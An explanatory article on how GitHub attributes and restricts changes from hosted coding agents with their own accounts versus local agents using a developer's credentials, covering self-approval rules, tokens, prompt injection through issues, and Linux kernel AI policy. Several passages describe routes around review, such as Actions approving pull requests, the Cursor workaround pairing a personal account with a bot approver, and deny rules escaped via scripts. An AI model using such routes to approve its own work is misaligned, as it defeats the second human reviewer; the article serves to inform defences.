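# Hosted coding agents with their own accounts and local agents that use a developer's credentials

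## Accounts, tokens and the rule against approving your own change

A coding agent is a program, built on a large language model, that changes software with little step-by-step direction. It reads a project's files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again. Other people benefit from the work once it enters a shared repository, which stores the project's code and its past versions. A repository accepts changes only from accounts with permission to make them, so an agent needs either its own account or the use of somebody else's. A hosted agent runs on a provider's servers and has its own account. A well-known example is GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, called Copilot coding agent until spring 2026. A local agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code started from a command line, works on a developer's machine with whatever credentials it finds or receives there, usually the developer's.

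This matters mainly because many software teams rely on a rule that someone other than the author must approve a change before it joins the main code. The rule is based on segregation of duties, the principle that no one person can both make a change and authorise it. A second reader then has a chance to catch honest mistakes, and anyone making a dishonest change needs an accomplice. However, the platform applies the rule to accounts rather than to people. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, a study of approvals at the author's own London startup, points out that anyone who treats an approval as evidence that a second person examined the change is assuming that an account stands for a person.

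### From branch to merge

Ana and Ben are developers with write permission on a GitHub repository. The team builds its product from the main branch, and changes to that branch require one approval.

To fix a bug, Ana starts a new branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main one untouched, and saves her edits there as commits. Each commit's header includes an email address taken from the settings of Git, the version-control program on her machine. GitHub links a commit to an account by matching that address to one on file, according to its *Troubleshooting commits*. The name displayed beside a commit therefore depends on those settings. If Ana had entered Ben's address, Ben would appear as the author of her fix, though he would not gain any access.

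Pushing, by contrast, requires a credential. When Ana uploads her branch, GitHub treats the account behind her credential as the pusher. She then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes, which others can comment on, approve or object to. The account that opens the pull request becomes its author, regardless of who wrote the commits. Manji found that this author field identified only the account, not the person or agent who had prepared the change.

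Automated checks run next, typically the project's tests. A team can make some of them compulsory, and each compulsory check must end as successful, skipped or neutral before anyone can merge. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, any person or integration with write permission can set the state of any check, unless the team has named one app as the only source it will accept.

Ben now reads the diff, the line-by-line comparison of old and new code, selects "Approve" and submits his review. Manji observes that the repository keeps only an account, a revision, a state and a time from this review. Either developer can then merge the change, and GitHub records which account did so and when. Ana's account pushed this change and opened the pull request, and Ben's account approved it. GitHub identified these accounts from credentials. The commit author is the only displayed name that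 GitHub took from an email address, and Ana could have typed any address she liked.

### Required approvals and what GitHub compares

None of this is compulsory until an administrator turns on branch protection, the set of platform rules that a change must satisfy before it enters a named branch. GitHub's newer version is called rulesets. The approval rules in GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* are nearly word for word the same as those on the older branch protection page. An administrator chooses how many approving reviews a pull request needs, and GitHub counts reviews from people with write permission. The team can also require approval from a code owner, a person or team it has named as responsible for particular files.

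GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* states the self-review rule: "Pull request authors cannot approve their own pull requests." GitHub counts the accounts with write permission whose latest review is an approval still in force, leaving out the account that opened the pull request. The requirement is satisfied when that count reaches the number of approvals required. In the example, one approval is required and Ana's account opened the pull request, so an approval from Ben's account is enough and one from Ana's does not count.

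That condition refers only to accounts and numbers. If Ana owned a second account with write permission, she could open the pull request from one and approve it from the other, and the comparison would give the same result as when Ben reviews. The platform compares accounts because it cannot identify people directly, and this works as long as each person has one account and keeps it private. An agent that uses a developer's credentials undermines that assumption in more than one way. GitHub has added a requester rule for its own hosted agent: the person who assigned Copilot to the task cannot approve the resulting pull request.

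The rule also has exemptions. GitHub says that branch protection does not apply to people with administrator permission by default, though a team can extend it to them. Rulesets instead have a bypass list, to which an administrator can add roles, teams or apps. An approval requirement with a broad bypass list is closer to a convention than a control. The requirement is assumed throughout to apply to both Ana and Ben.

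### New commits after an approval

The self-review rule restricts who can approve a pull request but doesn't require the approval to cover the latest commit. Suppose Ben approves Ana's pull request and Ana then pushes one more commit. Under the self-review rule alone, Ben's approval still stands, and Ana can merge a commit that nobody else has seen.

GitHub offers two optional rules against this. The first dismisses stale approvals. When Ben approves, GitHub records the state of the diff. If the diff later changes, his approval lapses and someone must approve the work again. A new commit by Ana changes the diff, and merging a related pull request into the main branch can too. The diff also depends on the merge base, the last commit that the two branches share. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) announced that a change of merge base would require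 fresh approvals, although approvals survive in most cases where the new base introduces no new changes. It also announced that pull requests could no longer combine approvals, which had allowed changes with no approved pull request to enter branches that required review.

GitHub's second rule requires somebody other than the last pusher to approve the "most recent reviewable push". It also compares accounts, in this case the approver's and the last pusher's, and it catches a case that dismissing stale approvals misses. Suppose Ben pushes a correction to Ana's branch and then approves her fix. He is not the author, so his approval satisfies the self-review rule, and he gave it after his push, so it is not stale. But nobody else has reviewed his correction. With the latest-push rule on, his approval is not enough. Ana can't supply the missing approval because she is the author, so a team of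 two is stuck until she pushes something further herself. Under GitHub's wording, Ben may then approve a change that is still partly his own.

The meaning of "reviewable" is not entirely clear in borderline cases. Manji's team often updated branches from the main one just before merging, but Manji had not tested whether GitHub treats such an update as a push that needs its own approval.

The rules on dismissing stale approvals and requiring approval of the latest push overlap. GitHub presents the latest-push rule partly as a compromise for large pull requests with many reviewers, where dismissing every approval at each commit would be tiresome. Older approvals then stay in place, and one approval from somebody other than the last pusher covers the new commits. GitHub calls dismissal the safer choice for teams worried that someone will slip unapproved content into an approved pull request.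 Some organisations, such as the UK Health Security Agency, require both. The agency's *Branch protection rules* also requires at least one approval in its GitHub repositories and forbids any bypass of the pull request itself.

### Credentials and the names they leave behind

GitHub identifies who is acting by the credential it receives, so everything above depends on who holds which credential. The credential affects both whose name goes in the record and how far the owner can restrict what a holder may do, two properties that people tend to confuse.

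A personal access token is a string of characters that a developer uses in place of a password, either on the command line or with the API, the interface through which programs send requests to GitHub. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* states that a token can do only what its owner can do, and that its settings can limit it further. The older of the two kinds is called "classic". When GitHub (2022) announced a replacement, it said that a classic token gives access to every repository and organisation its owner could reach, and may never expire.

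The replacement is the fine-grained token. Its owner limits it to the resources of one user or organisation, to chosen repositories, and to particular permissions such as reading code or writing to pull requests. The organisation can also insist on approving the token first. GitHub recommends fine-grained tokens where possible, but a developer still cannot use one to contribute to a public project of which she is not a member, or to work across several organisations at once.

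However narrowly Ana limits such a token's permissions, anything a program does with it is recorded under her name. Manji notes that on GitHub, the permission to open pull requests also allows submitting reviews. Ana therefore cannot issue a token that lets a program propose changes without also letting it approve Ben's.

A developer who uses SSH, a protocol for secure connections, keeps a private key on her machine and adds the matching public key to her GitHub account. GitHub treats a push made with that key as hers. GitHub's *About SSH* suggests safeguards such as a passphrase and a hardware key that must be physically plugged in. These limit who can use the key, but it still gives access to every repository the account can access. The key works only for Git operations, so someone who holds only Ana's SSH key can push commits as Ana but would need a token or a signed-in session to open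 or approve a pull request. A team that wants a key for a single repository can create a deploy key, which, according to GitHub's *Managing deploy keys*, belongs to the repository rather than to a person. It is read-only by default and never expires.

A GitHub App is software registered with GitHub as a separate actor, and it can authenticate in three ways. It authenticates as itself for tasks that concern the app itself, such as obtaining further tokens. To work on a repository, it authenticates either on behalf of a user or as an installation, which is the app as added to an account by a user or organisation. GitHub attributes an installation's requests to the app. This is the usual form of a bot identity, an account or app that belongs to software and is recorded as such. It is also the easiest to restrict, because whoever runs the app can request a token limited to named repositories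 and a subset of the app's permissions, and each token expires after an hour.

The same app can instead act on behalf of a user who has authorised it, and GitHub then attributes the request to that user. The app can take an action only if the user is allowed to take it, the app itself has permission to take it, and the app is installed on the account involved. If the app posts a comment for Ana, readers see Ana's picture with the app's badge on it. An entry in the audit log lists Ana as the actor but gives the type of access as a "GitHub App user-to-server token".

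GitHub Actions runs a project's automated workflows, such as scripts that test its code. At the start of each job in a workflow, GitHub creates a temporary token. This is an installation token for an app that GitHub installs on the repository, so the workflow acts under the app's name. The token's permissions are limited to that repository, and it expires when the job ends or when it reaches its maximum lifetime, whichever comes first.

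This token has narrow permissions, but it once let developers bypass the second reviewer. Ana could write a workflow, with no language model involved, that approved her own pull request, and the approval would come from the app's account instead of hers. In January 2022, GitHub added a setting to stop Actions from approving pull requests, because a user could otherwise satisfy the approval requirement and merge a change that no other user had reviewed (GitHub, 2022). To avoid breaking existing workflows, GitHub left these approvals allowed unless an administrator turned them off.

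### Impersonation and delegation

Security engineers distinguish two ways for one party to act for another, impersonation and delegation. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines both for OAuth, a widely used framework that lets a person authorize a program to use an online service on her behalf. In impersonation, party A receives the rights of party B within some defined context and is "indistinguishable from B in that context", so anyone who receives A's request is in effect dealing with B. In delegation, B may also hand over some of its rights, but A keeps its own identity, and everyone involved understands that A is acting as B's representative. A delegation token typically identifies both A and B.

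GitHub's tokens need not come from the exchange procedure that this standard describes, but its terms fit them well enough. A program that uses Ana's personal access token is impersonating Ana. Jones and colleagues state that impersonation can be limited in scope or time, so a fine-grained token that expires on Friday narrows the impersonation but does not turn it into delegation.

An app acting on behalf of a user is harder to classify. GitHub attributes the request to Ana, as in impersonation, but the badge and the log entry show that an app made it. The standard allows for this, since some parts of an identity system may have information about an impersonation while the recipient treats the request as B's own. The self-review rule presumably depends on the attribution, so an approval that an app submits on Ben's behalf would count as Ben's in the comparison.

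A bot identity gives a program its own name, but delegation also requires the platform to record whom the program is working for. GitHub does this for Copilot cloud agent's commits by listing Copilot as the author and the person who requested the change as co-author. Without the requester's name, GitHub could not refuse that person's approval of a Copilot pull request. When a local agent opens a pull request with a developer's token, GitHub records only the developer's name.

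## The case for hosted agents with their own account

The argument for giving an agent its own account is that a team can then treat the agent like a contributor they do not yet trust. The agent's work is recorded under its own name, the platform restricts what that account can do, and someone other than the person who set the task must accept the result. In *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open source project, whose code does not run in the project's workflows until a person allows it.

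The limits on an account's permissions hold even when the model behaves badly. An account without permission to push to main cannot do so, even if the model misreads an instruction such as "never push to main" or an attacker's text overrides it.

GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* also argues that the agent makes work more open. When a developer works with an assistant in her editor, the decisions they make are lost unless somebody commits them. Copilot cloud agent works on GitHub, where the whole team can follow each step in a commit or a log. GitHub sells this product, and the limits described below come from its own documentation rather than outside tests.

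### From the issue to the branch

Ana assigns an issue, an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests, to Copilot. She can add instructions and choose the branch Copilot starts from, but GitHub lets her pick only a repository she has write access to. Anyone can open an issue in a public repository, so without this limit a stranger could use Copilot to push code to a project they can't write to themselves.

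Copilot receives the issue's title, description and existing comments. This creates a risk of prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in text that the model is only supposed to read. GitHub withholds comments by users without write access. It also filters out hidden characters and text inside HTML comments, neither of which Ana would see on the page. But an outsider may have written the issue itself, and GitHub describes no filter for visible instructions. Ana can catch those by reading the issue before she assigns it.

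Later comments on the pull request can also start work. Copilot used to treat some ordinary comments as commands, but according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025), it now acts only when someone with write access mentions @copilot. Ben can therefore leave Ana a note without starting another session.

Each agent session, one run from the instructions to the last action, takes place in a temporary environment. A firewall restricts internet access by default, because Copilot could otherwise leak private code by accident or in response to a malicious prompt. GitHub's *Application card* states that the agent has no access to the secrets stored for Actions workflows, such as the password for a production server. It receives only the secrets that the team has set aside for it. A session covers one repository and lasts at most 59 minutes.

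Copilot cannot run Git commands directly. GitHub lets it save work only through simple pushes to a single branch, normally a new one whose name begins with "copilot/". A confused or manipulated agent can therefore damage its own branch, but it cannot overwrite Ben's work or change main.

When somebody asks Copilot for help on an existing pull request, it pushes its commits straight to that pull request's branch, a change that GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026) announced in March 2026. Before then it opened a second pull request on top of the first, and a developer can still ask for that. Pushing to the same branch is quicker, but it mixes Copilot's commits with a person's, which complicates the question of who may approve them.

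Copilot also checks its work before finishing. By default, it scans the code for vulnerabilities and exposed passwords, and looks up new dependencies in GitHub's database of security warnings. It also runs Copilot code review, a separate feature that comments on pull requests, and then tries to fix any problems these checks find.

### Names, signatures and logs

Each commit names Copilot as author and Ana as co-author, and since March 2026 it has also contained a link to the session log, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). If Ben wonders why Copilot rewrote a function, he can open the log to see the model's reasoning and the tools it used. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* says anyone with access to the repository can see these sessions. Ana can archive a session but not delete it. By contrast, sessions in GitHub's local tools are not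 shared by default, and their owner can delete them.

A commit's author field proves little by itself, so Copilot also signs its commits, and GitHub marks them as "Verified". According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), the signature is assurance that the agent made the commit and that nobody has altered it since. Signing also lets Copilot work in repositories that accept only signed commits. Until April 2026, owners of these repositories could not use Copilot there without an exemption.

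More recent changes make it easier for Ben to see that Ana asked for the code, and he can still see that an agent wrote it. A search for pull requests by Ana now includes those Copilot opened at her direction, according to GitHub's *Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches* (2026). Release notes used to credit Copilot alone, but they now credit a developer "with @copilot" in the example in GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026).

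### The draft and the tests

Copilot opens its pull request as a draft and requests Ana's review when it has finished. Nobody can merge a draft until someone marks it as ready for review. Copilot cloud agent cannot do that, and it cannot approve or merge pull requests. These limits address the most obvious risk, that an agent with write access would merge its own change without anyone reviewing it. They apply to the agent that writes code. Administrators can allow Copilot code review to approve pull requests, although this is off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

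By default, GitHub runs no Actions workflows on Copilot's changes, including the repository's own tests, until a user with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows". If the team requires those tests, the merge also has to wait for them.

The delay exists because a workflow runs code from the branch, often with access to tokens and secrets that Copilot lacks. Copilot could add a line to a test script that prints a deployment password, or change the workflow file to give the job wider permissions. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* asks reviewers to watch for changes in the workflows directory. Ana can click the button herself, since GitHub requires only write access.

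### The requester rule

Copilot's account opened the pull request, so the self-review rule stops only Copilot from approving it, which Copilot could not do anyway. If that were the only rule, Ana could describe a change, have Copilot write it and then give the one required approval herself. The requester rule prevents this by not counting her approval, much as if she had opened the pull request.

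GitHub has changed how it words the rule. In mid-2025, while the agent was in preview, GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot* told developers that they "won't be able to approve" pull requests they had initiated by assigning an issue to Copilot. By spring 2026, GitHub said that a requester can approve the pull request, but the approval "won't count toward the required number of approvals". The current wording also says that the approval does not count and that another reviewer must approve. GitHub's page on the agent's risks still says that the requester cannot approve at all.

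The two versions have the same effect on the merge. If the branch requires one approval, Ben must give it, and if it requires two, Ana needs Ben and a third colleague. But under the newer wording, Ana's approval can appear on the pull request beside Ben's, so an auditor who counts approvals by eye would find two where GitHub counts one. The newer wording, from spring 2026, also covers anyone who asks Copilot to create a pull request, for instance from a chat, while the 2025 version mentioned only issues that a developer had assigned.

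The rule works only if the repository requires approvals. If it does not, Ana can mark the draft as ready and merge it without a second reader. GitHub accurately describes its limits as requiring human review before merging, but in such a repository the only human reviewer may be the requester.

The documentation does not settle a harder case. Suppose Ana opens a pull request, and Ben, while reviewing it, writes "@copilot rewrite the validation". Copilot pushes new commits to Ana's branch and names Ben as their co-author. Under a literal reading of GitHub's rules, Ben's approval would count, even with the latest-push rule switched on, because he did not open the pull request or ask Copilot to create it, and the last push came from Copilot's account. He would then be approving work he had requested. If Ben had pushed the same rewrite himself, the latest-push rule would have discounted his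 approval. GitHub may handle the case differently in practice, so a team that uses Copilot this way would benefit from testing it.

None of this arises in Ana's original task. She reads the draft and marks it as ready, somebody starts the workflows, and Ben reads the diff and approves it. Either Ana or Ben can then merge it.

### Automations

Copilot can also work without anyone assigning it a task. An automation is a saved prompt that runs on a schedule or in response to an event in the repository, such as a new issue. Ana might create one that looks for failing tests every night, attempts a fix and opens a draft pull request. Each session would then start without her being there to request it.

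GitHub deals with this by attributing the work to the automation's creator. GitHub's *About Copilot automations* says that creators cannot approve the resulting pull requests, just as they cannot approve ones they create themselves. Ben therefore has to review the nightly fixes, even if Ana wrote the prompt long ago.

This is a sensible answer for a scheduled task, but it is weaker when somebody else's words trigger the work. If Ana's automation responds to new issues and Ben opens one, Ben's text may determine what Copilot builds. The pull request is attributed to Ana, and GitHub describes no rule that would prevent Ben from approving it. Anyone with write access can create an automation, and it stays private to its creator, so even the repository's administrators cannot see it. GitHub stores automations outside the repository, so a new prompt does not go through a pull request. Colleagues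 can see the prompt only in the sessions it starts.

Other limits also reduce the risk. Automations work only in private and internal repositories, and events from people without write access don't trigger them unless the creator allows it. The creator also selects which tools Copilot may use, so an automation that only labels issues can run without the tool for pushing code.

### Fixed limits and defaults

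The table shows which of these limits an administrator can switch off. "No" means that GitHub documents no setting to remove the limit.

| Limit | Can a team remove it? |
|---|---|
| Only people with write access can give Copilot a task | No |
| Copilot works on one repository and one branch, and opens one pull request per task | No |
| A session lasts at most 59 minutes | No, though a team can set a shorter limit |
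| Copilot cannot push to the default branch, or mark its pull request ready, approve it or merge it | No |
| The requester's approval does not count | No, but the rule has an effect only where approvals are compulsory |
| Commits carry a signature, the requester's name and a link to the log | No |
| Workflows wait for a person with write access | Yes |
| Security checks run on Copilot's code | Yes |
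| A firewall restricts internet access | Yes |
| Automations ignore events from people without write access | Yes |
| The repository's rulesets apply to Copilot | Yes, for rulesets that an administrator selects |

GitHub's current advice to companies preparing to enable Copilot agrees with the table on the main points. Copilot cannot push to a default branch or merge, rulesets apply to it as they do to human developers, and workflows wait for approval by default.

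GitHub disables Copilot in repositories with rules Copilot cannot follow, such as a rule that accepts commits only from certain authors. To address this, GitHub let administrators exempt Copilot from chosen rulesets while keeping them in force for people (*Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets*, 2025). Copilot now signs its commits, so a rule requiring signed commits is no longer a reason to exempt it.

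Administrators can use the content exclusions setting to tell Copilot to disregard certain files, but the cloud agent can still read and change them. For important configuration files, GitHub recommends requiring a code owner to approve changes. This keeps unwanted changes out of main but does not stop Copilot from reading the files.

### Does the wait for approval cost too much?

Many developers would object first to having to click a button to start the workflows. An agent is useful partly because it can try something, see the tests fail and try again within minutes. If Copilot finishes at noon and Ana comes back at three, the repository's tests don't run for three hours, and she may have to click again after the next push.

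On 13 March 2026, GitHub added a setting that lets repository administrators skip the approval, saying that the wait slows feedback on Copilot's work. It left the approval on by default. GitHub warns on the settings page that skipping it may let unreviewed code by Copilot gain write access to the repository or reach the secrets stored for Actions.

Waiting for approval is probably less of a problem than the objection suggests, because Copilot can run tests in its own environment before it pushes. Only tasks that depend on the repository's workflows, such as a test that needs a secret, have to wait. Those are often the workflows in which unreviewed code could do the most harm. A project can skip the approval with little added risk if its workflows hold no secrets, their tokens can only read, and someone has made sure that changing a workflow file cannot give it more access.

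The new setting can also create a risk if an organisation still allows Actions to approve pull requests, which a setting GitHub added in 2022 can prevent. If Copilot's workflows run immediately, Copilot could in principle push a workflow that approves Copilot's own pull request. The approval would come from the Actions app, which is neither the author nor the requester. Administrators who want faster tests can prevent this by turning off approvals by Actions first.

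### Which agents the limits reach

The more serious objection is that GitHub can impose these limits only on agents it runs. It can confine Copilot to one branch because it controls the credential and the push. If Ana starts a local agent with her own token, the agent can push wherever she can, its commits don't have to link to a log, and the rules for requesters don't apply because GitHub has no record that anyone requested the work.

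This is true even of GitHub's own local tool, Copilot CLI, which runs in a developer's terminal. It asks for permission before it changes files or runs potentially dangerous commands, but Ana can turn off these prompts with a single option. Even if she leaves them on, she answers them herself, so they protect her machine from the agent but don't involve a second person.

GitHub has answered part of the objection by bringing competing agents onto its platform. In February 2026 it opened a preview that let customers on two of its plans assign issues to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, as they could to Copilot (GitHub, 2026). Later that month it described the three as sharing one platform with unified governance (GitHub, 2026). Claude and Codex each act through their own GitHub App, and their actions appear in the audit log. A developer who prefers Claude to Copilot therefore does not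 have to run Claude locally.

GitHub says that these agents are subject to the same protections, mitigations and limitations as Copilot cloud agent. The protections initially differed, because GitHub began automatic security checks on Copilot's code in October 2025 but did not extend them to Claude and Codex until June 2026, according to its *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026). GitHub's general statement implies that the requester rule also covers these agents, but its descriptions of that rule mention only Copilot, so a team should test this before relying on it.

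A hosted agent that runs outside GitHub's own platform may not always use the same kind of account. Cursor, a code editor with AI features, offers automations that can open and approve pull requests. In a thread on its forum, *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*, a user complained that one automation could not approve another's work. According to the reply, all the automations act as a single bot, "cursor[bot]", so GitHub's self-review rule blocks the approval.

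The reply then suggested a workaround. If the user connects a personal GitHub account, the automation that writes the code opens its pull request under the user's name, while the automation that approves it still acts as the bot. GitHub accepts the approval because it comes from a different account, but the same company's software has written and approved the change, and no second person has read it. The user wanted this for minor, low-risk updates, for which it may be reasonable. But switching from the bot identity to a personal account took one setting, and the agent still ran on the provider's servers.

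GitHub's newer products also make the boundary less clear. A developer can now start Copilot CLI in a cloud sandbox, an isolated environment on GitHub's servers. GitHub says that the sandbox uses her existing Copilot CLI sign-in and follows the same policies as Copilot cloud agent, but not which account pushes the code. She can also resume the session in her own terminal and continue working there. If she then opens a pull request with her own credentials, GitHub will list her as its author, even though most of the work was done on a hosted machine.

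## The case for local agents that use the developer's account

Defenders of local agents argue first that the record of a change should name the person who has to explain and repair it. Ana chose the tool, set the task and decided that the result was good enough to propose. If the change breaks the product two months later, her colleagues will ask her about it, because the agent session will be over. These defenders see a coding agent as a tool like a compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions and has no account of its own, so they think the pull request should come from Ana's account.

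The view also fits how people work with these tools. Ana may write half a function, let the agent finish it and then rewrite most of the result. Crediting each commit to either a person or a bot would misrepresent that work. Using a bot's name can also lead people to take less responsibility for the code. If a bad change appears under the bot's name, Ana can blame the bot, and Ben may assume that she had already checked the code.

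### Sign-off in the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel has a similar written policy. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to each patch, or proposed code change, to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. In the kernel documentation, *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line because only humans can legally certify the statement. The person who submits the patch must review all the generated code, check that it complies with the licence and take full responsibility for it.

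The policy came out of the 2025 Maintainers Summit, an annual meeting of about 30 kernel developers. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the attendees considered human accountability non-negotiable and did not want purely machine-generated patches. Root.cz's *Linus se vyjádřil k AI v jádře* reports that Linus Torvalds, who created the kernel and still leads its development, wanted the documentation to treat AI as just a tool and take no side in the wider argument about it.

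Under the first version of the policy, contributors who used a language model were also supposed to disclose this in an "Assisted-by" line naming the model. In July 2026 the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed shortening the line to "Assisted-by: LLM". He argued that naming the model gave software companies free advertising and reviewers little information (Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*). An intermediate version of the Linux kernel documentation used his shorter form, but the current version has no such line.

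The maintainers agreed to drop it at their summit on 8 October 2026, mainly because so few people complied. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) cites a count in which about 10 percent of the changes for Linux 7.3 carried the tag. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90 percent of contributors now use language models. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second is a share of contributors rather than changes, but reviewers could clearly learn very little from a missing tag.

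Torvalds defended the decision by arguing that if using a tool showed that a developer did not understand the code, the project should ban compilers and text editors as well. His standard was "I expect people to understand what they are doing." Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, objected that people learn from a rule what a project expects of them, even if some ignore it, and that the kernel has always had contributors who ignore rules.

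The comparison with compilers does not address Pinchart's point that a reviewer may want to know how a patch came about in order to decide how closely to read it, even if its author is competent. Maintainers at the summit partly accepted this. They still want the information and suggested that contributors put it in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. That same week, Torvalds published a series of patches and disclosed in the description that Claude Code had produced the code, the tests, the review and the first draft of the text under his direction.

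### Who else takes this position

LWN, a Linux news site, described a similar proposed resolution, apparently for the Debian project. Contributors would have had to "fully understand" their submissions, vouch for their security and technical merit, and explicitly label AI-generated work. The proposal would also have barred them from using generative AI tools with private project information, such as embargoed security reports. This restriction matters for local agents because an agent on a developer's machine can often read whatever she can.

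A member of Fedora's forum wrote in the thread *Bad example?* that Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers, asks contributors to disclose AI use in the pull request's description. According to the same member, the project forbids "Assisted-by" lines in commit messages because of concerns about product marketing.

These projects may not be typical. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) says most open source projects have banned or heavily restricted contributions from language models, though it gives no count.

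Makers of local agents also place responsibility on the developer. Partly as a disclaimer, GitHub tells users of Copilot CLI, "You are ultimately responsible for the commands you allow the agent to run." GitHub also tells users of its hosted agent that they are responsible for reviewing what it produces, even though that agent has its own account. So a company can hold Ana responsible for the work without believing that the agent should act as her. The argument from accountability shows that her name belongs in the record, but not that the agent's name should be left out.

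The kernel's policy gives even less support to an agent that pushes with a developer's credentials. Under its procedure for finding and fixing bugs, the assistant may commit a fix on the contributor's machine, but it must leave the result for that person to review and "must never send anything itself". The contributor reads the patch, signs it and sends it, and a maintainer has to accept it before it enters the kernel. Ana's credentials, by contrast, let her push to her team's repository, approve Ben's changes and merge, so an agent that uses them can do far more than an assistant that drafts a patch for somebody to email.

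### How a local agent gets access

A local agent can usually act as Ana without any special setup. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Copilot CLI and the agent in the Cursor editor can all run commands on her machine. When the model generates a command, the program around it, often called the harness, runs the command and returns the output to the model. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents have a dedicated commit tool, but agents more commonly use the shell, the same command line that a developer types into.

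Suppose Ana asks Claude Code to fix a bug and push the result. The harness runs "git push", and Git looks for a credential just as it would if she had typed the command herself. Most developers let Git store a token so they don't have to enter it each time. Git sends the stored token to GitHub, which records a push by Ana. The model may never see the token. Keeping secrets out of the conversation therefore protects against leaks but does not stop the agent from using them.

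An SSH key works in much the same way. If Ana has already unlocked the key for her login session, a command started by the agent can usually use it too. A hardware key that requires a touch for each use means Ana has to be there, though she may not know which command she is confirming. An SSH key alone does not let the agent open or approve a pull request.

The agent can use "gh", GitHub's own command-line client. Ana signs in once and the client stores a token. The agent can then run one command to open a pull request as Ana and another to approve somebody else's, if the token has the required permissions.

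The remaining route is a connector, a program that gives the model a list of actions it can take on an outside service. Many connectors use a common standard called the Model Context Protocol, or MCP. Once Ana gives a GitHub connector a token or signs in through it, the agent can read issues or open pull requests without using the shell. If she provides a personal token, the agent again acts under her GitHub account.

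These routes are separate from the account used to pay for the model. Ana signs in to Claude Code with Anthropic and to Codex CLI with OpenAI, and neither sign-in by itself gives access to her team's repository. Copilot CLI normally uses her GitHub account for both the model and the repository, but she can also connect it to another company's model without signing in to GitHub. According to GitHub, she then loses the GitHub MCP connector, GitHub code search and the command that hands a session over to the hosted Copilot agent. The agent could presumably still push through the shell, using the token that Git has stored on her machine.

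### Prompts, deny lists and sandboxes

Local agents have limits on what they can run. Before running a command, the harness can check it against a set of permissions and ask the developer what to do. The usual choices, according to Robbes and colleagues, are to allow every use of a tool, ask each time or forbid the tool entirely.

Copilot CLI, for example, first asks Ana whether she trusts the folder in which she started it. By default, it can use that folder, its subfolders and the system's temporary folder. When it needs to run a command that could change something, she can allow the command once, allow that tool for the rest of the session, or refuse and tell the agent what to do instead.

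The middle choice covers more than it may appear to, because it approves a type of command rather than a single command. Dev Leader's *The GitHub Copilot CLI Permission Model* (2026), a developer's guide, repeats an example from GitHub's documentation. If Ana lets the agent delete one file with "rm" and approves that command for the session, the agent can later delete a whole folder without asking.

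Ana can also set rules in advance. She might allow the agent to read files and run the tests but deny "git push". A deny rule takes precedence even if she has allowed all other tools, so this suits anyone who wants to read the agent's work before it leaves the machine. But the rule covers only the named command, so the agent might still change the repository through a connector or a script that contains the command.

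Copilot CLI's checks on files and web addresses have a similar weakness. The program identifies the files a shell command will touch by looking for text in the command that resembles file paths. It finds web addresses by matching patterns, so it can miss an address that is disguised or stored in a configuration file. Dev Leader therefore treats these checks as protection against accidents rather than a firm security boundary.

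Teams can add a hook, a short script that runs before each use of a tool and can block it. A hook might refuse every push by an agent. A team can store its hooks in the repository so that everyone gets the same ones, but they work only if the agent on Ana's machine runs them. GitHub does not check this before accepting her push.

A sandbox is stronger because it restricts what a program can reach, whatever command the program uses. If the sandbox hides Ana's stored credentials or blocks connections to GitHub, the agent cannot push. Copilot CLI has a local sandbox, still in public preview as of July 2026, that limits access to files, the network and system functions. A sandbox helps only if someone configures it with credentials in mind, because one that lets the agent use Ana's token and reach GitHub also lets it act as Ana.

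Copilot CLI's "--allow-all" option, also called "--yolo", turns off its prompts and its checks on files and web addresses. Users often have a good reason for choosing it, because an agent that stops every few minutes for permission cannot work alone. GitHub says people who run Copilot CLI in autopilot mode, in which it carries on without asking, will typically give it full permissions. An employer can block this option in Copilot CLI by policy, but another agent on the same machine would follow its own settings.

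All of these limits apply to the tool on Ana's machine, and the repository enforces none of them. When her pull request arrives, Ben cannot tell from GitHub's record whether she approved each command or left the agent running unattended with every check disabled, so he has to rely on what she tells him.

### Trailers and branch names

Some agents leave a sign of their involvement, most commonly a commit trailer, which is a line at the end of the commit message. By default, Claude Code adds one that begins "Co-authored-by:" and gives a name and email address for Claude, while Ana remains the commit's author. Other agents add a line such as "Generated by", and a few list themselves as the author.

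An agent's name can also appear in the branch name, as in "codex/fix-login". Robbes and colleagues searched GitHub in October 2025 and found that the way agents' work is marked varies by tool. Anthropic's standard email address appeared as author or co-author in about 2.7 million matches, compared with 20,700 matches for branches beginning with "claude/". For Codex, they found about 2.1 million matches for the branch name and only 305 for its email address. These counts are approximate and combine hosted and local use.

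If Ben sees from these signs that Claude helped write a change, he can ask Ana how she tested it, or look harder for the kinds of mistakes that language models make. A trailer also records the mixed authorship of a commit more accurately than a single account name can.

But a trailer is text that anyone with access to the commit message can write or leave out. Claude Code has a setting that turns it off, and Robbes and colleagues saw instruction files that told agents never to sign commits. Ana could also edit the message before she pushes, or add Claude's name to a commit she wrote entirely herself. She could choose the branch name just as easily. GitHub's approval rules compare only accounts, so a "Co-authored-by: Claude" line doesn't affect who may approve a pull request.

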